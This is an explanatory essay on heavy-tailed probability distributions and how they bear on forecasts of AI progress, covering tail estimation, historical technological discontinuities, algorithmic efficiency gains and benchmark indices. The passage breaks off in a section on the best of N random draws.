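# Heavy-tailed distributions and forecasts of AI capability growth

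## What a heavy-tailed distribution is and how one is recognised

A heavy-tailed distribution is a probability distribution in which very large values, though rare, are common enough to dominate totals and averages. City size is a standard example. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the average population of a city, town or village in the United States as 8,226 at the 2000 census. This average is of little use because a significant share of Americans live in places several orders of magnitude larger. Statisticians and insurers have long worked with such distributions, which now also appear in arguments on both sides of the debate about how fast AI will improve.

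Some writers argue that heavy tails make extreme AI capabilities more likely than a steady extrapolation suggests. If the sizes of advances have a heavy tail, the small and medium-sized advances on record are a poor guide to the largest one still to come. In the blog essay *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey argues that under one kind of heavy tail, very large jumps are inevitable over a long enough period.

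Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from heavy tails. One argument is that rare events dominate such a distribution but the past contains few of them, so a confident forecast of an extreme outcome rests on very little data. Runchey also accepts that nobody could predict the size or date of any single jump. Another argument is that the heavy tail lies in the difficulty of the remaining problems, in which case the last part of the work may take longer than everything before it.

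### Survival functions and the exponential dividing line

The survival function of a quantity, written S(x), is the probability that the quantity exceeds x. The name comes from the study of lifetimes, where S(80) is the share of people who live past 80, but the definition also applies to sizes, costs and difficulties. The tail is the behaviour of S(x) at large x.

The exponential distribution is the boundary between light and heavy tails. Its survival function is S(x) = e^(−x/b), where b is the mean. Increasing x by b multiplies the survival probability by about 0.37, whatever the starting value of x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its S(x) eventually falls more slowly than that of every exponential, however large the exponential's mean. In symbols, e^(tx)·S(x) grows without bound for every positive t. Some definitions also require infinite variance, which excludes the lognormal distribution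 described below, although it is heavy-tailed under the broader definition given here.

Five families cover most of what comes up in the debate about AI.

- The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a tail that falls roughly like e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. This is faster than any exponential. Adult height is close to normal. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of only 4.8. For American towns the same ratio is above 150,000.
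- The exponential distribution describes the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter beside a steady source.
- The Weibull distribution has S(x) = e^(−(x/b)^κ), where b sets the scale and κ is the shape. At κ = 1 it is the exponential again. With κ below 1 the tail is heavy, and the curve also goes by the name of stretched exponential. The number of entries in people's email address books seems to follow one, according to Newman.
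- The lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, so that S(x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ). Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. It arises when many independent factors multiply together. Counts of North American bird species, which range over five orders of magnitude, are probably lognormal.
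- The Pareto or power-law distribution has S(x) = (m/x)^α for all x above a minimum m. Many quantities follow it only above some threshold, and people then speak of a power-law tail. The populations of US cities above roughly 50,000 inhabitants fit one well.

The table gives the chance of exceeding 10, 100 and 1,000 for one member of each family. All five have a median of 1.

| Distribution | Exceeds 10 | Exceeds 100 | Exceeds 1,000 |
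|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 0.5 | 1 in 10^72 | practically nil | practically nil |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^301 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.5 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 3.3 billion |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 490,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 63,000 |

Values drawn from the Weibull and the lognormal are both more likely than values from the Pareto to exceed 10 or 100 times the median, but less likely to exceed 1,000 times the median. Which tail is heavier depends on the far end of the range, so someone who had only seen values up to 100 times the median could easily rank the three distributions in the wrong order.

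### The tail index

The exponent α in the Pareto formula is the tail index. A tenfold increase in x divides S(x) by 10^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Newman and Clauset et al. instead use α for the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. The tail index is therefore their published exponent minus one, so their 2.37 for US cities corresponds to a tail index of 1.37.

A Pareto distribution has a finite mean, αm/(α − 1), only if α is above 1, and a finite variance only if α is above 2.

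At α of 2 or less the variance is infinite. Any sample still has a standard deviation, but it tends to keep growing as more data come in. The usual rule that the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size also no longer holds. Halving the error usually takes four times as much data, but it takes about eight times as much at α = 1.5 and about two thousand times as much at α = 1.1.

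At α of 1 or less the mean is infinite as well. Any list of solar flares has a finite average intensity, but Newman points out that this is a poor guide to the average of the next list, because every so often a list will contain a flare that outweighs all the others. Newman fits exponents to twelve quantities. Eight have an α of 2 or less, including three (solar flares, wars and family names) below 1.

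The index α also determines how much of a total the largest items hold. If α is above 1, the top fraction P of items holds a fraction P^((α−1)/α) of the total. The top fifth holds 34% at α = 3, 45% at α = 2 and 86% at α = 1.1. As α falls towards 1, the share of any top group, however small, approaches 100%. Newman fits an α of about 1.1 to American fortunes, but the 86% is better treated as an illustration than as a finding about wealth, because Clauset and colleagues found that the same list of fortunes fails their test for a power law.

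Heavy tails also change how large sums arise. When two independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 add up to more than 20, at least one of them exceeds 20 by itself in only about 10% of cases; usually two fairly large draws combine. For two independent draws from a Pareto distribution with m = 1 and α = 1, the figure is 85%. With a threshold of 1,000 instead of 20, the Pareto figure rises above 99% and the exponential figure falls to 0.2%. Mathematicians call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. For all the heavy-tailed families in common use, the chance that a sum of n independent terms exceeds a very high level x is close to n·S(x), which is also roughly the chance that at least one term exceeds x by itself.

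### Hazard rates and remaining life

When the quantity is a duration, the hazard rate also describes its tail. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that the duration ends in the next moment, given that it has lasted so far. It equals h(x) = −S′(x)/S(x), the speed at which S falls divided by S.

For the exponential, the hazard rate is 1/b at every age. A Geiger counter that has been silent for a minute is no more likely to click in the next second than one that has just clicked, and the expected remaining wait is always b. For the Weibull, the hazard rate is (κ/b)(x/b)^(κ−1). It rises with age if κ is above 1, as for car tyres and elderly people, and falls with age if κ is below 1.

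For a Pareto distribution, the hazard rate at age x is α/x, so something that has lasted twice as long is half as likely to end in the next moment. Its expected remaining life is x/(α − 1) if α is above 1. With α = 2, this equals its present age, so something that has lasted ten years will last another ten on average. With α of 1 or less, the expected remaining life is infinite, but the median is still finite; at α = 1, the median equals the present age. The Lindy rule, that the life expectancy of a book or a technology grows with its age, is a claim of this kind.

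The hazard rate of a group can fall with age even if none of its members gets stronger. Suppose half the light bulbs in a batch have a constant hazard of 1 per year and half have a constant hazard of 0.1. The batch starts with a hazard of 0.55. After five years nearly all the fragile bulbs have failed, so the hazard of the batch has fallen to 0.11.

The same arithmetic applies to effort. Suppose that the time needed to fix a software bug has a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, and a programmer has already spent ten hours on one without success. The expected further time is twenty hours. After twenty hours without success, it would be forty. Under such a tail, the longer someone has worked without success, the more work they should expect to remain. This is the mathematical basis of the argument that heavy tails push a goal further off.

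### Estimating a tail from data

Taking logarithms of the Pareto formula gives ln S(x) = −α ln x + α ln m, which is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic axes. The usual method is therefore to plot the data on such axes, look for a straight line and read off the slope.

Clauset and colleagues show that data can look roughly straight on logarithmic axes without coming from a heavy-tailed distribution. They drew 100 values, all above 15, from each of three distributions, a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. All three samples looked roughly straight, even the one from the exponential, which has no heavy tail.

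The slope is also unreliable when the data do follow a power law. In another trial they generated 10,000 values with a true α of 1.5 and fitted a line to the histogram. The line gave an α of 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widen in proportion to x. Both estimates imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite, and both had small calculated margins of error. Lines fitted to the cumulative counts came much closer to the true α for these data.

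A better tool is the Hill estimator. It picks the α under which the observed values would have been most probable, and the formula is short. Take the n values above m and compute

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m),

with a standard error of about α̂/√n. In words, the estimate is one divided by the average logarithm of x/m. On the 10,000 artificial values it gives 1.50 ± 0.02. For a case small enough to check by hand, take the values 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20, with m = 1. Their logarithms add up to 5.66, so α̂ is 5/5.66, or 0.88, with a standard error of 0.39. Five observations cannot settle even whether the mean is finite. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 values as a rough minimum, and at α = 1.5 that still leaves a standard error of 0.21.

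The analyst also has to choose m, since few quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values. If m is too low, values that do not follow the power law distort the estimate, and if m is too high, usable data are discarded. Clauset and colleagues choose the m that minimises the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). In a deliberately hard test case, they needed about 1,000 values above m for good results.

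The Hill estimator returns a number for any data, so none of this shows that the power law is the right model. Clauset and colleagues add two tests. They first simulate many data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and count how often the simulated data lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, they reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare how probable the data are under the power law and under other distributions, and favour one only when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

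They ran the procedure on 24 data sets that scientists had conjectured to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, including the populations of US cities. The seven that failed included some famous supposed power laws, such as wealth and the intensity of Californian earthquakes. Passing did not rule out other distributions. The power law fit well with no plausible alternative only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. The lognormal fit the city data just as well, and they could rule it out for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files requested from the web.

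A lognormal is hard to tell apart from a power law because it bends downwards only slowly on logarithmic axes. The lognormal in the 100-value example has μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and its local slope is 0.85 when x is 15, 1.35 when x is 150 and 1.88 when x is 1,500. Of the values above 15, only about 8 in 100 exceed 150, and 1 in 500 exceeds 1,500. A sample of 100 therefore rarely contains values large enough to make the bend obvious.

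The difference matters when extrapolating. Given plenty of data from that lognormal above 15, the Hill estimator gives an α of about 1.03. Under a power law with that α, the chance that a value above 15 also exceeds 150,000 is 1 in 13,000. The true chance under the lognormal is about 1 in 36 million. Clauset and colleagues warn of the same problem in forecasts of major earthquakes and meteor impacts, because curves that are indistinguishable within the range of the data can differ enormously outside it. The problem also applies to forecasts of extreme AI capabilities, which lie outside the range of the data almost by definition.

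### The tail depends on the scale

All of this assumes a given scale for x. Changing from metres to feet leaves α unchanged, because it multiplies every value by a constant, but squaring the values or taking their logarithms changes how heavy the tail is.

Let X have a Pareto distribution with m = 1, and let Y = ln X. The probability that Y exceeds y is the probability that X exceeds e^y, which is e^(−αy), so Y is exponential with mean 1/α. This is why the Hill estimator can estimate α by averaging the logarithms and inverting the result. Taking logarithms turns the heaviest-tailed family on the list into the exponential, the boundary between heavy and light tails. It also turns a lognormal variable into a normal one.

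Whether earthquakes have a heavy tail depends on whether their size is measured by amplitude or magnitude. The Richter magnitude, as Newman explains, is the base-10 logarithm of the largest amplitude of ground motion, so a power law in amplitude is an exponential in magnitude, which does not have a heavy tail.

Raising a variable to a power has a milder effect. If X has tail index α, then X^c has tail index α/c. Newman reports an exponent for the diameters of moon craters that corresponds to an α of 2.14, but warns that this fit is rougher than the others. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so the areas have an α of 1.07. If volume grows with the cube, the volumes have an α of 0.71. The same craters then have diameters with finite variance, areas with infinite variance and volumes with infinite mean.

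This causes no trouble with craters, since everyone can say whether they mean diameter or volume, but it causes a lot with AI capability, which has no agreed scale. Ideally, capability would be measured on at least an interval scale, where equal differences stand for equal amounts, as a difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the thermometer. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which developers compare AI models, do not provide such a scale. A model with a higher score on a mathematics benchmark is probably better at mathematics, but we can't tell from the scores whether going from 40% to 50% is as large an improvement as going from 80% to 90%. The scores only put models in order, so any stretching of the scale that preserves that order fits them equally well.

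Whether capability scores have a heavy-tailed distribution can depend on the scale chosen. Percentage scores stop at 100, so their distribution cannot have a heavy tail, whatever happens to capability. Converting the scores to odds of success makes a heavy tail possible, since odds have no ceiling and a rise from 99% to 99.9% becomes a rise from 99 to 999. Taking the logarithm of the odds may remove the heavy tail again. Composite indices also depend on a choice of scale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index by assuming a particular S-shaped curve between a model's capability and its score, and that assumption determines the spacing of the index.

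Runchey faces this difficulty when asking whether jumps in AI capability follow a power law. Each improvement in thousands of record-breaking benchmark results could be counted as a jump, but its size would depend heavily on the benchmark's age, because scores can rise a lot on a new benchmark and only by fractions of a point on an old one near its ceiling. Every correction for this adds its own assumption. Runchey concludes that nobody can run the test at present because there is no stable measure of size. That seems right for capability in general, and it gives reason to doubt confident claims of either heavy-tailed jumps or smooth progress.

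Forecasters can avoid this problem by replacing "capability" with a quantity that has its own unit, such as dollars of revenue, attempts per success or hours of work. The tail of a distribution measured in hours is well defined, so people can use data to argue about it.

Forecasts of AI progress often use a measure called the time horizon, given in hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of measurements published by the evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI model on the tasks, fits an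 S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rate as a function of task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works; on the tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than a person. A model also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on each task at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

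Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice another, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. Suppose four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, each as large as all the earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, the three gains are equal. The same record can therefore show accelerating leaps or a steady climb, depending on the scale chosen.

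Any argument from heavy tails has to begin by specifying which quantity has the heavy tail. Without that, no one can check the claim that "AI capability is heavy-tailed". A heavy tail in the size of advances would make a sudden leap more likely, while a heavy tail in the difficulty of problems would leave some very hard problems unsolved after the easy ones were solved. Task lengths and the lifetimes of trends also have their own tails. The same formulas apply in each case, but they can support opposite forecasts.

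## Whether AI progress comes from a few large advances

If the distribution of advance sizes has a thin tail, progress over a period is the sum of many advances of similar size, and the next period will probably resemble the last, so extrapolating a trend works well. If the tail is heavy enough, one or two advances account for much of the total, and a trend fitted to years without such an advance leaves out the main source of progress.

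Suppose that progress over some period consists of 100 independent advances. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution, the expected size of the largest is about 5.2 times the mean (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 5% of the expected total. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and shape parameter α, the expected size of the largest of n advances is close to Γ(1 − 1/α)·n^(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, and the expected total is n·α/(α − 1). With α = 1.5 and n = 100, the largest advance has an expected size of about 58, which is 19% of the expected total of 300.

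| Distribution of sizes | Largest of 100, share of total | Largest of 10,000, share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 19% | 4% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 63% | 41% |

These are ratios of expected values, and in most runs the largest advance is smaller than its expected value. With α = 1.5, the largest of 100 advances averages 58 but is below 28 in half of all runs, because a few runs with enormous advances raise the average. The largest advance's share also depends on the number of advances. If AI research consists of 10,000 small improvements, the largest contributes only a few per cent of the total even with a fairly heavy tail, unless α is close to 1.

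The tail affects the size of the next record more than its likelihood. If the sizes of advances follow any continuous distribution that stays the same, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 advances will be larger than all of the last 100. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, an advance that beats the old record has a 35% chance of being more than twice as large as that record. Under the exponential distribution, that chance is about 0.6% if the old record is at its expected size.

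### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, have argued since about 2008 over how large the steps in AI will be. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on his use of the word, records that unusual lumpiness is the main reason he can see for expecting one AI system to pull far ahead of all others. A team that made a large enough advance could jump past its rivals. Hanson doesn't expect this, because in innovation generally most of the value has come from many small improvements.

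Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, announced in 2017. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than earlier versions that had used them. Yudkowsky stressed that the program had discarded everything people knew about Go and still improved very quickly.

Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change anyone's estimate of the overall distribution, just as one big earthquake barely changes the estimated distribution of earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. If the Hill estimator gives an α of 1.5 for 50 past advances, with a standard error of 0.21, then a 51st advance 100 times the minimum size would lower the estimate to 1.34, which is within one standard error. A second one of the same size would lower it to 1.22.

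So the reply holds for someone who already believes that the sizes have a heavy tail, but not for someone who believes the tail is thin. Under an exponential distribution, a value 100 times the median is practically impossible, so one such observation would be enough to reject the exponential. Hanson himself compared AI advances to earthquakes and terrorist attacks, where very large events are a normal part of the record, so he more or less grants that AI will occasionally produce very large advances too. The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody has measured AlphaGo Zero and a few hundred other advances on one scale, so its relative size is a matter of impression.

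Hanson also proposed a test. If machine learning were lumpier than other sciences, its citations should be more unequal, since bigger advances attract more of them. He pointed to research showing that citation counts in most disciplines follow the same curve, close to a lognormal, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. He expected recent machine learning to look much the same but did not present figures for it.

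But a lognormal distribution is also heavy-tailed. With σ = 1.5, the top 1% of papers would hold about 20% of all citations. *Lumpiness* raises this objection, asking whether power-law citations are already lumpy and whether ordinary lumpiness is enough for one team to leap ahead. Finding that machine learning is no lumpier than chemistry would rule out the claim that AI is exceptional, but it would not show how often a normal field produces an advance much larger than the others. To argue that such advances rarely give anyone a lasting lead, Hanson needs the historical record rather than the citation curve.

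Citation counts may also be a poor measure of the size of an advance. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, which would produce a similar distribution of citations in every field regardless of the papers' worth. Hanson himself noted that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly or vastly better than the second. He thought this unlikely and asked for evidence.

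Small ideas can also produce large jumps. *Lumpiness* means that researchers need many small insights, most of which change little, until one completes the set and the system suddenly works far better. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum essay, explains that most technologies improve more gradually because they combine many component inventions and usually work fairly well without some of them. Each component may go abruptly from useless to useful, as happened repeatedly with guns, while the performance of the whole rises gradually. The essay allows exceptions for technologies that cannot work at all until every part is in place, and for fields with so little effort that a few people can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did with aircraft. The second exception hardly fits AI today, given the money that goes into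 it, but the two sides disagree about whether the first one does.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Counting jumps in other technologies is one way to estimate how common they are. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) by the forecasting research group AI Impacts covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Because that gain took 5 years, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

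*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, spread over 20 of the trends it covers. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of the large ones were also robust. Ten events account for all 14, including the first Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

Taken at face value, these counts imply a very heavy tail. If 39 of the 88 jumps above ten years also exceed 100 years, a Pareto fit gives an α of about 0.35, and the mean is infinite for any α of 1 or less. Most of this heaviness comes from the unit of measurement. Each gain is divided by the earlier rate of progress, so a moderate gain after a long flat stretch counts as a very large jump. Explosives had improved by a factor of about four in a thousand years, which is why the atomic bomb counts as a jump of roughly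 7,000 years. Measured in each trend's own units, the large robust jumps supplied 14% of total progress on average, or 38% in the trends that had at least one.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the accelerating, hyperbolic trend that the earlier warships seem to follow.

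AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. It chose those trends because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, so 32% is a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 of the 50, and thought even that might be too high.

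Grace's account of the Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden record. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump. Somebody tracking the range and speed of aircraft could have anticipated it. AI could conceivably have a similar threshold, for instance if a system becomes useful for some job only when it can do every part of it.

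The study found little evidence of discontinuities in AI itself. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no discontinuity equivalent to more than ten years of progress. AI Impacts also found none that large from AlexNet, the neural network whose results in a 2012 image-recognition contest started the deep learning boom, but this was a weak test because it had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison. Hanson argued that image recognition departed much less from its trend after accounting for the extra hardware and effort behind AlexNet.

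AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that artificial general intelligence will be an exception to the usual pattern of progress. One argument is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would yield most of the benefit at once. The group replies that people have invented many simple things before, mostly without large jumps. Another argument is that small changes to the brain had huge effects in human evolution. The group replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people turned out to be good at. AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess and shogi, was a discontinuity, and it questioned whether anyone had previously put much effort into playing several games with one system. None of the arguments persuaded the group that a large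 jump was more likely than the low base rate suggests, but it treats the question as open, and it wrote the review before it had finished counting past discontinuities.

### Which changes made language models cheaper to train

Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, has a clearer unit than most measures of AI. It seems to have grown fairly smoothly in older areas of computing. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 survey by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of optimisation problem, where improvements tended to be incremental. Grace warned, however, that the sample favoured problems with fast progress and good measures.

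The record for language models looks much less even. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design, which Google researchers published in 2017. The team replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor, adjusted the learning rate and retrained the model. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

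Most of the components mattered little. A newer activation function cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding the positions of words cut it by 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules changed the compute needed by less than 5%. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal signals at a stable size. The gains also overlapped. The individual estimates for four changes multiply to a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

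A much larger gain came from the switch to the Transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that dominated language processing before 2017, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. In both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer in the style of 2017. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with its training compute. The advantage is proportional to that compute raised to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles it.

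Gundlach and colleagues call a change of this kind scale-dependent. They identified one other, the 2022 Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The earlier Kaplan rule favoured larger models too strongly, and the compute wasted by following it grows with scale.

Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gain from the Transformer is a factor of 352, from the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and from the scale-independent changes together about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, together account for 88%. The earlier abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published with the ICML conference gave a total of 6,930 times, about twice the revised figure, but attributed a similar share,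 close to 90%, to the scale-dependent changes.

The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the curve in place at a compute level inside the measured range, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes still supply most of the logarithmic gain throughout that range. Tuning is a more serious worry, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

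Other estimates of the Transformer's contribution are considerably smaller. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that it was equivalent to almost two years of algorithmic progress, less than a fifth of the progress from 2012 to 2023. If efficiency doubled every eight months, as Epoch's researchers estimated, that is a gain of just under a factor of 8. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. By all of these estimates, the Transformer was a large advance. Whether it was one of several large advances or far larger than any other depends on an extrapolation that nobody has checked by training an LSTM at the scale of a modern model.

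Gundlach and colleagues also show how a single jump can look like steady progress. In their example, a series of models is trained with more compute each year, and all of them are Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a variant that uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming the variant always saves a factor of two. Nobody invents anything after the first year, and the growth comes from using more compute on an old invention. An observer who compares each new model with an old baseline could easily mistake this growth for a stream of new ideas, so a smooth efficiency curve is weak evidence that advances are small.

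Small laboratories benefit far less from such advances. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 operations of training compute, algorithmic progress over about a decade may have amounted to a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to better hardware. Small laboratories also have a harder time spotting the next such advance. A change that would reduce the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of 100 may save almost none in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so a team that can run only small experiments would sensibly discard it.

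The main consequence for forecasts is that compute and algorithms aren't separate sources of progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 commentary on the earlier figures, compares efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. Efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen by a factor of 155, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the Transformer.

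This bears on whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that progress accelerates even with compute and human researchers held fixed. Forethought argues that the evidence could make an explosion seem either less or more likely. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which makes an explosion less likely. But if each new level of compute opens up its own set of algorithms, past progress is a poor guide to what automated researchers would find at an unexplored level, and there might be much more to find.

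*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the first of these points. Economists conventionally assume that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, C = A·T, so better algorithms can raise capability without limit. In the paper's alternative, capability rises in proportion to algorithmic quality only while T exceeds A. A sudden leap in A then brings limited gains until developers build the computers to exploit it. The paper calls this an extreme case. It also treats the evidence against the conventional formula as conclusive, which seems too strong for an extrapolation with such wide margins of error. Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor their critics have good data on the newest methods, such as using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Forethought thinks these methods probably depend on scale too.

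### Why the overall record looks smooth

Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no obvious leaps. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth has been fairly steady since that single change of pace.

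AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress, and nothing in this record comes close. The pace before April 2024 was about 8 points a year, so a discontinuity would have required a jump of about 80 points, roughly twice the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. This standard is very demanding on a trend this steep. A model that scored 15 points above its predecessors would bring a year of progress at once, which many people would call a leap, but it would fall far short of the ten-year threshold.

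Combining many benchmarks hides some jumps. If an index averages 40 benchmarks and a new method raises the score on one of them by 40 points, leaving the others unchanged, the index rises by one point. Epoch's index uses a more complicated formula, but it also dilutes a leap in one narrow skill, even though someone whose job depends on that skill would notice the full improvement.

Competition hides other jumps, because the frontier score records only the best model from any developer. If the leading model scores 140 and a rival improves its best score from 125 to 142, the rival has jumped 17 points but the frontier has risen by only 2. Such changes of leader are common. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with 53 points on 7 September 2026, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. When several developers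 are close together, the frontier can rise steadily even though each developer advances in irregular jumps.

Developers also bundle improvements, so one new model may contain dozens of changes to its data, architecture and training. Relative to its size, the combined effect of these changes varies less from one release to the next than the effects of individual changes do. If an advance helps little at first but more as compute grows, as Gundlach and colleagues say the Transformer did, its effect is spread over years of releases.

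An advance that suddenly raised nearly every benchmark far above the best existing model would still show up in the index, so the index is good evidence that none has happened since 2023. It is much weaker evidence about how large the individual ideas behind the models were. Forethought considers reinforcement learning for reasoning probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, and researchers cited by Gundlach and colleagues equate the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Yet the index rose more steeply in those years without a sudden jump.

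A direct test would look at the distribution of jumps instead of the curve they add up to. Runchey proposes one based on self-organised criticality, a theory from physics that describes systems such as a sandpile as grains are added. Most grains do nothing, some set off small slides, and a few set off huge ones, so that the sizes of the slides follow a power law. He says that testing whether AI behaves like this would take at least a few hundred jumps, driven by one kind of input and measured by one definition of size, with sizes that span two or three orders of magnitude. None of the three data sets he considers meets all of these conditions. The record benchmark results lack a consistent measure of size. Gains per doubling of compute have a better unit, but there have been only 25 to 30 doublings since about 2010, across very different kinds of neural network. He counts perhaps a dozen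 moments when a new ability reached the public, such as the release of ChatGPT, and says there is no agreed way to measure any of them.

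## How the search for ideas depends on the tail

Like Runchey, economists who study innovation have no single scale for all past advances, so some model the search for ideas instead. In these models, each new idea has a random value, and people use only the best idea so far. The tail of the distribution of values then determines how much better a large search does than a small one. This matters for AI because AI systems can supply ideas in very large numbers.

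### The best of N draws

If N independent draws come from a distribution with survival function S(x), the chance that all of them fall below x is (1 − S(x))^N, which is close to e^(−N·S(x)) when N is large. This chance rises from near 0 to near 1 as N·S(x) falls from well above 1 to well below 1. The best draw therefore usually lies near the value of x at which S(x) = 1/N. Solving this equation for x shows how the best draw grows with N.

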